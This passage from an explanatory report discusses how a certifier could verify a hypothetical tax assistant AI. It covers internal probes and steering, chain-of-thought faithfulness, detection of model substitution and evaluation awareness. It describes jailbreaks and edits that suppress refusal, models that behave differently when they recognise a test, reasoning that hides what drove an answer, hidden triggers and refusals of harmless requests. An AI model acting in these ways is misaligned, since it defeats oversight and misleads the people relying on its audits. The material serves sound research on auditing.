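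The theorem also shows only that some models defeat every fast filter. The model in the proof has a special mode for unlocking puzzles, and nobody has shown that the tax assistant's model has one. Ball and colleagues answer that an outside body that cannot see inside a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains. This is a good reason not to certify a filter for every model at once. It is a weaker reason not to certify one filter for one named model, although a certifier with black-box access could not rule out such a hidden mode.

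Their second theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the reply, even filters that run for longer than the model. It also assumes that judging whether a reply is harmful may take far more computation than the filter or the model can perform. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise. A filter can recognise a fake invoice if the user has admitted in the conversation that the work never took place, but if the user has lied about it, no amount of computation on the text will reveal whether the work took place.

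Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot ensure safety, and that auditors should have access to internals such as the weights. Access would let a certifier run experiments that are impossible from outside. It would not by itself give her a proof that covers every input, because the hardness results of Feng and Stiller already assume that she has a complete description of the model.

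## Looking inside the model for evidence that it evaluated the condition

If the company gives the certifier the assistant's weights, she can look for direct evidence that the model evaluates whether a request is lawful. She would have to show three things:

1. The model's activations carry a signal for lawfulness.
2. The signal agrees with the lawyers' rulings across varied requests, including lawful requests that sound alarming and unlawful ones that sound innocent.
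3. Changing the signal changes the reply.

A probe can test the first two. The third requires steering, which means changing the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs.

### Reading a signal with a probe

As a transformer processes a prompt, it keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Researchers call it the residual stream. To build a simple probe, the certifier runs the model on 100 unlawful and 100 lawful requests and records the list at one layer and one token. She then averages each group and subtracts:

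*v* = (average for unlawful requests) − (average for lawful requests)

The result *v* is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new request, she multiplies the model's activations on that request by *v*, entry by entry, and adds the products. A high score classifies the request as unlawful.

Most of the published experiments concern harmfulness, a related condition. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, built probes for harmful requests in 12 small open models. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averaging method reached a mean AUROC of 0.975, and a refined version reached 0.982. The refined probes also averaged at least 0.975 on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

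A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, the refined probes caught about 80% of the harmful ones. If a lawfulness probe performed equally well and one request in 200 were unlawful, then out of 20,000 requests it would correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 199.

A probe may also detect something other than the condition. In Llorente-Saguer's raw data, the harmful requests used to build the probes ended in a full stop and the harmless ones usually didn't. A classifier that used only the final punctuation scored above 0.99, better than the probes, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before building them. If the tax certifier takes her unlawful requests from court files and her lawful ones from accountants, her probe may distinguish the sources of the requests rather than whether they are lawful.

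Even a probe that reads the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, are both 1 for unlawful requests and 0 for lawful ones, but the reply depends only on *a*. A probe that reads *b* classifies every request correctly, although *b* has no effect on the reply.

Something similar happens in real models. Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the models whose weights other people had edited to remove refusal. The probes' AUROC stayed within 0.003 of its value on the original models. The edited models still carried the signal for harm but no longer refused in response to it.

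### Steering towards harmfulness or towards refusal

There are two common ways to steer. One is to add a multiple of a direction to the activations. The other is to erase the direction. If *h* stands for the activations and *u* for the direction scaled to length one, erasing it gives

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models that controls refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous. A direction can control refusal without representing the reason for refusing, although researchers often assumed afterwards that this one represented harmfulness.

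In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens that the chat software adds after it. They had noticed that the models refused harmful requests much less often without those added tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there.

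Two groups of requests were especially informative: harmless requests that a model refused and harmful ones that it answered.

| Request | At the end of the request, activations resemble those for | At the end of the prompt, activations resemble those for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests that the model answered | Harmful requests that the model refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful requests that the model refused | Harmless requests that the model answered |

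In the first row, the model refuses a request that its activations initially classify as harmless. Similarly, a tax assistant could refuse a question about invoices that an internal signal had correctly marked as lawful.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* mentions another explanation for the last column. The activations there might also represent harmfulness, and the model might have misjudged these requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to steering. They calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

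Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so refusals alone could not show how the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues devised a test in which the model had to report harm with a word that normally signals agreement. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly". Either reversing the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

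The harmfulness direction is hard to explain as a push towards particular words, because it produces refusals in one experiment and "Certainly" in the other. Both results are consistent with it signalling that the request is harmful. The results for the refusal direction are less clear. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" about the cake as a sign that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same. But the refusal direction may simply make "No" more likely, since it also produced "No" about the bomb, where that was the wrong answer. If so, the test can't show whether the judgement changed.

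Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal as a filter. On harmful requests disguised by persuasion, the filter was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. Retraining models to accept harmful requests barely changed the signal.

In July 2026, Chua, Wu and colleagues followed this up in *HARC* with an analysis of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They found that the two directions separate only at some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions nearly coincide around the twelfth layer and are nearly perpendicular in later layers, so a certifier who reads the wrong layer would mistake the two signals for one.

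The three jailbreaks affected the signals differently. Asking the model to play a character left the harmfulness signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewording the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, while the refusal signal, oddly, rose. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. As the model wrote its harmful reply, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the first two jailbreaks and more weakly for the third. A probe that reads only the prompt would therefore pass some harmful requests as harmless, so the certifier should also read the activations during the reply.

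Chua and colleagues found the same arrangement of directions in five model families. They then trained two models to activate harmfulness and refusal together, and the average success rate of jailbreaks fell to less than a quarter of its previous level. The training also included examples of refusals, so linking the two may not account for the whole improvement.

### From harmfulness to lawfulness

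Startari's theorem assumes that no function inside a language model computes a condition. These experiments make that assumption very hard to defend for real chat models. Several of the models tested have an internal signal that tracks harmfulness, and changing that signal changes their answers.

None of this shows that the tax assistant's model has a signal for lawfulness. The model may represent a request for one small fake invoice as barely harmful and a question about a legal but aggressive tax shelter as very harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can differ between risk categories, so the direction for weapons may be of little use for detecting tax fraud.

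Lawfulness also depends on facts that mostly don't affect harmfulness, such as the country and the date. A good test for the certifier is to take a tax deduction that one country allows and another forbids, keep the user's request word for word, and change only the country named in the company's instructions. A signal that tracks lawfulness should change from lawful to unlawful, or the reverse, while one that tracks suspicious wording should stay the same.

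A steering result averaged over many requests, like a refusal rate, is weak evidence about any single answer. But for a recorded reply, the certifier can repeat the run with the same random draws and the signal erased. If the model now answers a request it had refused, the refusal depended on the signal in that run, although the signal may still have represented the law incorrectly.

If the refusal remains, she can't conclude that the model didn't use the signal. Suppose the reply depends on whichever of two numbers, *a* and *b*, is larger. The model uses both, but erasing only one doesn't change the reply, because the reply then depends on the other.

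She also has to repeat the work for each new version of the model. Llorente-Saguer found that chat training rotated the harmfulness direction in a small Gemma 3 model by 73 degrees. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe built on the earlier version caught only 18% of harmful requests in the chat version, compared with 75% for a probe built on the chat version.

### The model's own account of its reasons

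Asking the assistant why it refused, or reading its chain of thought, would take much less work. That helps only if the text is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the reply.

Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the hint was acknowledged in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

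These rates determine how much a certifier can learn when the assistant's reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the word "fake" influenced a refusal, and the reasoning doesn't mention the word. If the assistant acknowledges such influences 90% of the time and never reports one that didn't occur, the probability drops to 9%. If it acknowledges them only 40% of the time, the probability drops only to 38%.

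The rate for a given model depends heavily on the test. Young cites a 2025 experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also from 2025, Chua and Evans measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Training a model to reason seems to raise the rate, but a certifier can't copy a rate from the literature. The choice of judge also matters, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

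The visible reply is less informative than the reasoning before it. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Yet outsiders often can't see the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's interface returned only summaries as of May 2026. Anthropic's could return the full text, but it left the reasoning out by default for some of the company's newest models.

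Reasoning can also fail to explain the answer that follows it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer, and only GPT-4o clearly changed its reasoning along with its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a probing experiment in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning.

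Written reasoning is therefore better at exposing failures than at ruling them out. If the assistant writes that an invoice is for work that never took place and then produces the invoice, the certifier has good evidence of a serious fault. If the assistant cites the tax code and refuses, she has a plausible explanation but still needs an experiment to find out whether the refusal depended on the law.

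### When the text cannot show the difference

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) uses two theorems to argue that someone who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell grounded answers from plausible fabrications. This matters for the tax assistant, which might cite a ruling that does not exist.

The first concerns the model. A model is honest here if it gives the answer with probability at least 1 − ε when a question has one, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when it has none. Suppose a user asks what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and in world B it doesn't. A model that receives only the question has the same reply probabilities in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to give the answer and abstain, each with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities add up to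 at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no model that receives only the question can be honest in both worlds.

The proof assumes that the model's reply probabilities are the same whether or not the study exists. In practice, the model's weights come from training data, which would probably be different if the study existed. The theorem therefore applies only to facts that left no trace in the training data.

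In the second theorem, the model can also look at documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds, but a supervisor may not be able to teach it to. The supervisor sees the text and can check a claim only if the check stays within a fixed resource limit. If checking a fabricated answer would exceed that limit in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward, so training pushes the model the same way in both. Adding supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passes on, but it can help if they go back to the original reply or consult outside sources.

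Mason and Anand checked their formal results by computer, so the remaining doubt, as they say, is whether the definitions fit real systems. The budget assumption often doesn't fit the tax assistant, because a lawyer can look up a cited ruling in minutes. The theorem doesn't apply to claims the supervisor can check within that budget. It does apply to claims that no amount of reading could settle, such as whether the model evaluated lawfulness before replying.

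The experiments tested four small models on 100 questions with known answers and 100 with none, many of them about invented people or diseases. When asked how confident they were, the models tended to report more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers (AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36).

However, treating higher model confidence as a sign of fabrication gives an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72. Combining other features of the text, such as length, gave an AUC of up to 0.70. The text therefore carried some information about which answers were fabricated, even though the theorem treats the two cases as identical to the supervisor.

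The best single signal came from the token probabilities, which require grey-box access. For each token, Mason and Anand calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

which is zero if the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more options. In the earlier example, in which a refusal had a probability of 88% and a helpful opening 12%, it is about 0.53 bits. An even split would give 1 bit.

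Entropy reached an AUC of 0.757. When Mason and Anand used it to choose which 30% of answers to check, final accuracy rose from 75.8% to 90.2%. Checking the longest answers instead raised it to 87.6%, so the gain from using entropy rather than length was fairly small.

Entropy measures the model's certainty, not whether its answer is true. On questions about citations the signal reversed, because the models were more certain when they invented references than when they gave real ones. Refusals can also have low entropy, just like confident correct answers, so the certifier couldn't tell from low entropy in the assistant's refusal whether the model had considered the law. Mason and Anand add that it might be possible to train a model to produce misleading entropy values, and that providers increasingly withhold token probabilities.

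### What deeper access buys

A certifier who has to negotiate for access needs to know how much that access would help. The three audit tasks of Goyal and colleagues give some figures.

Deeper access reduced the average error on the fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own network was large enough to use them. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance at catching a developer who substituted one response for another, no matter how many queries the auditor sent. Access to raw scores raised the AUROC by 0.08, and access to hidden layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

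For detecting lies, 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without access. Using 3,000 transcripts with access gave 0.98. But on kinds of lie absent from the training data, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access, and on one kind it fell to about chance. Many of the training examples came from models told to lie, so the probes may partly have learned traces of those instructions. The tax certifier should likewise test her probe on kinds of fraud she left out when building it.

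Access also mattered in an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in 2025, in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team that could only query the model did not. The result supports deeper access in general, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful team also had the training data.

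Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that evaluators need such access to the most advanced models, mainly because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, and found signs of such recognition in 6.5% of cases, while the written reasoning mentioned it in only 0.8%. The 6.5% depends on the quality of the probes, but an evaluator who had only the text could not have investigated the difference.

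Apollo Research asks for full chains of thought, activations, the ability to fine-tune and steer the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to get whatever access the company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in getting this access. Its argument also concerns deception and loss of control, whereas a tax certifier who wants to support the mechanism claim might need only activations and steering.

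### Several mechanisms can fit the same evidence

Suppose the certifier finds a signal that matches the lawyers' judgments, and steering along it changes the replies. A sceptic can still object that other mechanisms would have produced the same results.

Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the probing method, which need not be the feature the model uses. He read the same layer of the same models in two ways, once at the prompt's last token and once by taking the highest value of each number across all the prompt's tokens. The two harmfulness directions were about 73 degrees apart. Both worked well, and erasing the first left the second almost as accurate as before. Researchers also disagree about how to represent refusal. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues describe safety behaviour with several directions at right angles to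 one another, where earlier work had used one.

Steering has the same problem. If the unlawful requests used to build the direction were also ruder than the lawful ones, adding the direction also adds some rudeness, and the model may be refusing because of the rudeness.

The best reply is to choose experiments for which the rival explanations predict different results. Zhao and colleagues did this with their question about harm. If the harmfulness direction had only pushed the model towards refusal words, the answer about the cake would have stayed "No". The certifier can rule out rudeness by building her direction from equally polite requests, and she can rule out suspicious wording by changing only the country. She can never rule out every alternative, because there is no complete list of them.

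She doesn't have to identify a unique mechanism, though. She could certify how often the signal agreed with the lawyers' rulings and how often reversing it reversed the reply, each with a confidence bound. If 299 randomly chosen requests all passed both tests, she could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 such requests would fail either test. The lookup table from the earlier argument could not pass, since it has no signal to reverse. If two mechanisms would give the same results in these tests, her statement would be true whichever one the model used.

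But they may behave differently once the law changes, which was the tax authority's main reason for asking about the mechanism. The certifier can test part of this in advance. She can invent an amendment that forbids a common deduction, add it to the documents the assistant reads, and ask about that deduction. If the model's signal for lawfulness and its reply both change, and both change back when she removes the amendment, the authority has some reason to expect the assistant to follow a real amendment too.

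## Whether test results hold for the system people use

The refusal counts, proofs and steering experiments described so far concern the assistant that the certifier examined, but taxpayers use a service that the company runs months later on its own servers. Her results apply to that service only if it is still the system she tested and behaves with taxpayers as it did with her. The company can swap the model the day after the test, and even if the model is unchanged, it can behave differently in a test than it does with real requests.

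### What can change behind the same name

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways for a provider to save money without the customer noticing. With filters and sampling settings added, the list for the tax assistant would include these:

- The provider sends some requests to a smaller or older model, perhaps only when its servers are busy.
- It compresses the model by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 (quantization), or skips some of the layers.
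- It replaces the written instructions with a shorter set, or cuts off the early part of a long conversation.
- It gives the model less time to reason.
- It loosens a filter or changes the temperature.
- It returns a stored answer to an earlier, similar request.

The tax company may not know about all of these changes, because it probably rents its language model from another firm.

A change can matter even if it affects few requests. If a tenth of the unlawful requests go to a cheaper model that answers 5% of those it receives, the overall failure rate is at least 0.5%. A certificate with the earlier bound of 0.31% would then be wrong.

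### Comparing the replies

The weakest check needs nothing but replies. The certifier keeps a sample from the tested system, later sends the same prompts to the public service, and asks whether both sets of replies could come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) put several kinds of audit into this form. A common statistic for it is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of replies within each set with their similarity across the two sets:

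MMD² = (average similarity within the old set) + (average similarity within the new set) − 2 · (average similarity between the sets)

The certifier can measure similarity by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. To check whether a result is larger than chance would produce, the certifier shuffles the two sets of replies together many times and recalculates the result each time.

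Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several such checks and found them poor at detecting compressed models. Classifiers trained to tell a model's replies from those of its compressed version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Models asked to identify themselves gave only their family and developer, and usually changed their answer when instructed to claim another identity. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and collects one reply to each.

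Honest providers complicate these tests, because they choose different temperatures, default instructions and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by running a local copy of the claimed model and scoring each reply separately:

*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the local copy gave that token. *H*ₜ is the expected surprise at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. A reply with a total surprise of 140 scores 4 if the model's own replies would average 100 with a standard deviation of 10.

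A higher temperature makes all the replies more surprising, so the test first finds the temperature at which the scores come closest to cancelling out. It then counts the replies that still score above 3, because a substitute model tends to write some replies that the claimed model would rarely write at any temperature. The auditor sets the permitted count by simulating honest services with 16 to 19 configurations.

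*API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services that offered two open models. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the replies, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, calibrated to the same range of honest settings, detected nothing. But *API-TAIL* failed badly when the substitute was an older version of the same Qwen model, served by its own developer with default settings. It missed this substitute every time when it wrote a tenth of the replies, and 93% of the time when it wrote a quarter.

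An audit of this kind costs less than 16 cents in charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU, the type of processor that runs these models. A certifier could afford to run it every month, but at the highest false-alarm rate she would have a 58% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once a year, so she should treat a flag as a reason to demand stronger evidence. She also needs the claimed model's weights from a source she trusts. Getting them is easy for an open model but requires the developer's help for a closed one.

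### FARE and certified image generators

Images give an auditor more evidence than text does, because a generator leaves faint traces in the pixels. In September 2026, Yao and Juarez published a method in *FARE* for checking whether a single image is consistent with a certified generator. The auditor needs only images from that generator.

While the provider is cooperating, the auditor collects 100,000 images and trains a small network on square patches cut from them. Each filter in the network's first layer predicts a pixel from its neighbours and passes on only the prediction error. This removes most of the image's subject and leaves the fine traces.

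The network also needs examples to reject, and the training program makes these from the certified images. It searches for small alterations that the network would still accept as genuine, then trains the network to reject them. It does the same with blurred, noisy, compressed and cropped copies. To judge a new image, FARE averages the scores of its most suspicious patches. Yao and Juarez set the threshold on another 10,000 certified images, so that FARE wrongly rejects about 1% of genuine ones. At that threshold, it caught the following shares of images from changed generators:

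| Change | Images caught |
|---|---|
| A generator from another family | 99% |
| Another version or training variant from the same family | 93–96% |
| Same generator, weights in 4 bits | 97–99% |
| Same generator, weights in 6 bits | 86–93% |
| Same generator, 5 steps of noise removal instead of 20 | 98–99% |
| Same generator, 10 steps instead of 20 | 81–89% |

The best of the six competing methods caught, on average, less than 20% of changes in model family or version. FARE is least accurate when the provider makes small changes, and it caught 86% of changes between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the two most similar versions.

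A 1% false-alarm rate is still high for a busy service. If 100 of 10,000 images come from another version of the generator, FARE catches about 93 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% lowers detection to between 62% and 72% for changes of version or training variant. Averaging the scores of five images raises detection to at least 98%, but only if all five come from the changed generator. A provider who mixes a few images from a cheaper generator into each batch would weaken the signal, so Yao and Juarez focus on single images.

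They also attacked their own system, altering images with full knowledge of the network. When the alterations were nearly invisible, fewer than 1% of the images that FARE had caught evaded it. With no limit on visibility, 78% did. The results assume that the provider was honest when the auditor collected the first images, and that the contract forbids every change, even routine compression. Yao and Juarez have not tested FARE on a commercial service.

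### Hashes of the weights

A hash function can provide the digital fingerprint that the identity claim requires. It turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, such as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash. If the certifier records the hash of the tested weights and later gets the same hash from another file, she can be practically certain that the two files are identical.

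The calculation is quick. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes, which a server that reads two gigabytes a second can hash in 70 seconds. She should also hash the instructions, filters and settings, which are tiny by comparison.

A matching hash shows that somebody hashed the tested file, but the service may be running a different one. If the company's engineer calculates the hash and sends it to the certifier, the certifier has to trust the engineer. An inspector who calculates it on the company's server doesn't have to rely on the engineer's report, but the check only covers the day of the visit.

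She can tell from a different hash that the file has changed, but not whether the model's behaviour has. Her old results can't settle that either, so she needs to test the new version. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* gives a theoretical argument that black-box tests of one version cannot guarantee how the model will behave after an update.

### Hardware that signs for what it loaded

Secure hardware connects the hash to the running service. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot read or alter through ordinary software. They can also prove to an outsider which program they loaded, which engineers call remote attestation:

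1. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the program that it loads.
2. It signs this hash, along with a fresh random number from the certifier, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The certifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program she reviewed.
4. That program hashes the model's weights, refuses to start if they are not the certified ones, and answers over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

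The random number prevents the company from reusing an old signature. The third step works only if somebody has read the program, since a program that forwards every request to a cheaper model elsewhere would also have a valid signature.

The certifier no longer has to trust the tax company's word but, as Song points out, does have to trust the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from timing and similar clues. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that these environments are not designed to be secure against someone with physical access, and that manufacturers have given up some protection against physical attacks to keep them fast. This may be acceptable to a customer who worries about other tenants in a data centre, but it is a more serious concern in certification, because the company being checked may own the data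 centre.

Large models also run on several GPUs at once, and attestation does not yet cover everything that connects them. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer using Nvidia's B300 systems can verify the processor and the GPUs' protected mode, but not the software that manages the connections between GPUs or the tables that direct traffic over those connections.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% on Nvidia's B200 with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but the survey also reports small slowdowns on the older H100, under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

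### Proofs that a reply came from a committed model

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust either the provider or the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, a string that works like a hash but can also be designed to reveal nothing about the weights. Each reply then comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

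Checking such a proof can take far less work than running the model. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The verifier chooses a random column of numbers *r* and compares *C* · *r* with *A* · (*B* · *r*). If any entry of *C* is wrong, the results almost certainly differ. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion steps and the check takes about 300 million. Proof systems use related tricks for every layer of the model, and the commitment lets the verifier check the proof without having the weights.

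In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a system of this kind, FlashProve. One purpose is to let users detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for proving.

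*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival to FlashProve and compares the two systems. FlashProve works on a model with about 400 billion parameters and hides its weights. By default, though, its proof covers a single token, and it doesn't check the random sampling of words or detect if the provider cuts a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling. For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, a proof takes one GPU about 93 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text, and costs 6.4 cents. One processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open models.

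Both systems produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one companies usually run, because ordinary servers round their sums and a proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic. In one of Solberg's comparisons, the whole-number version of a model had a different most likely token from the original at nearly one position in seven. On newer models, the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A certifier relying on such proofs should run her refusal tests on the whole-number version, and the company has to serve that version to taxpayers.

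Song's own system avoids this by proving random samples of the ordinary rounded computation, but its guarantee is looser. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Most of the reported measurements come from small models.

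To check the identity claim, the certifier can choose replies at random after taxpayers have received them and ask the company to prove only those. By the rule of three, if 299 proofs are all valid, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 replies came from something other than the committed model. At Sable's price for texts of 4,096 tokens, the proofs would cost about 19 dollars.

These proofs show where a reply came from, but not whether it was lawful. Cryptographers can also prove that a committed model passed an audit, but *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a proof over a fixed audit dataset does not cover other data.

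### Models that recognise a test

Even a proof with every reply would leave the second question open, because the committed model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Test requests often contain signs that they are tests. For example, the company in the prompt might have an invented name, the sums might be round, and the user might ask for fake invoices in the first message.

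According to *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, tests of a model's intentions are reassuring only to the extent that the model can't reliably tell them from real use. This is hardest to achieve for catastrophic behaviour, because a test has to be safe to run and a capable model may notice that nothing in it could do real harm. A tax certifier has an easier job because a fake invoice looks the same in a test as in a real fraud.

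The measured rate of evaluation awareness depends heavily on the method. In the tests of Mythos Preview described earlier, the rate was 6.5% when measured from internal signs, about eight times the rate measured from the written reasoning. A certifier can't assume that either rate applies to the tax assistant.

Suppose the assistant recognised 6.5% of her 3,000 unlawful requests, or 195, as tests and refused them for that reason. If those 195 were a random selection, her bound of 0.31% should rise only to about 0.33%. But if they were exactly the requests that the assistant would answer in real use, for example because they were the most elaborate frauds, the true failure rate could be almost 7%.

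A model that recognizes a test doesn't distort the results if it behaves as it would otherwise. The certifier can check this by sending each request twice, once with a note saying it is a test and once with the account history and untidy details of a real customer. If the assistant refuses more often with the note, her original results probably look too good.

With white-box access, she can also use a probe to find the signal for recognition, weaken it by steering, and check whether the system refuses less often. She should compare the result with the effect of an equally strong push in a random direction, because any disturbance of the activations might reduce refusals. As with the signal for lawfulness, an unchanged refusal rate wouldn't rule out a second signal.

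### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026), Srivastava calculated how wrong a black-box test can be when unsafe behaviour depends on a hidden trigger, which is any feature of a request that switches that behaviour on. The trigger appears in at most a share ε of test requests and at least a share δ of real ones, where δ is larger than ε. Without the trigger, the unsafe model's replies are identical to a safe model's. *L* is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between requests with the trigger and requests without it.

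The tester draws *m* requests at random from the test distribution, sees the replies, and estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava's main result is that for any method of estimation, the expected error is at least

(δ*L* / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the unsafe one. The reasoning is short. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test request contains the trigger, and the tester then sees the same replies from both models. In use, their average harm differs by at least δ*L*, so no single estimate can be close for both. (The same reasoning supports a bound twice as large, with a 2 in place of the 4.)

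For example, the tax assistant refuses every unlawful request that users type but answers any that comes with a spreadsheet. Only 1 in 10,000 requests in the certifier's collection has a spreadsheet attached, compared with 40% of real unlawful requests.

She sends 3,000 requests. The probability that none has a spreadsheet is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. In that case, she sees no failures and calculates an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for her collection, but in use the assistant answers 40% of unlawful requests. Srivastava's formula gives an expected error of at least 7.4 percentage points for one of the two models. She would need almost 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one spreadsheet.

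The result makes the strong assumptions that the tester never sees real requests and that the unsafe model shows no sign of the danger when the trigger is absent. A real assistant that mishandles spreadsheets would probably mishandle pasted tables too, so the certifier might notice the problem. Srivastava also assumes that the two models' replies to the trigger are completely different, but the proof works without this assumption. Srivastava says the theorem concerns worst cases and doesn't imply that typical models have such triggers.

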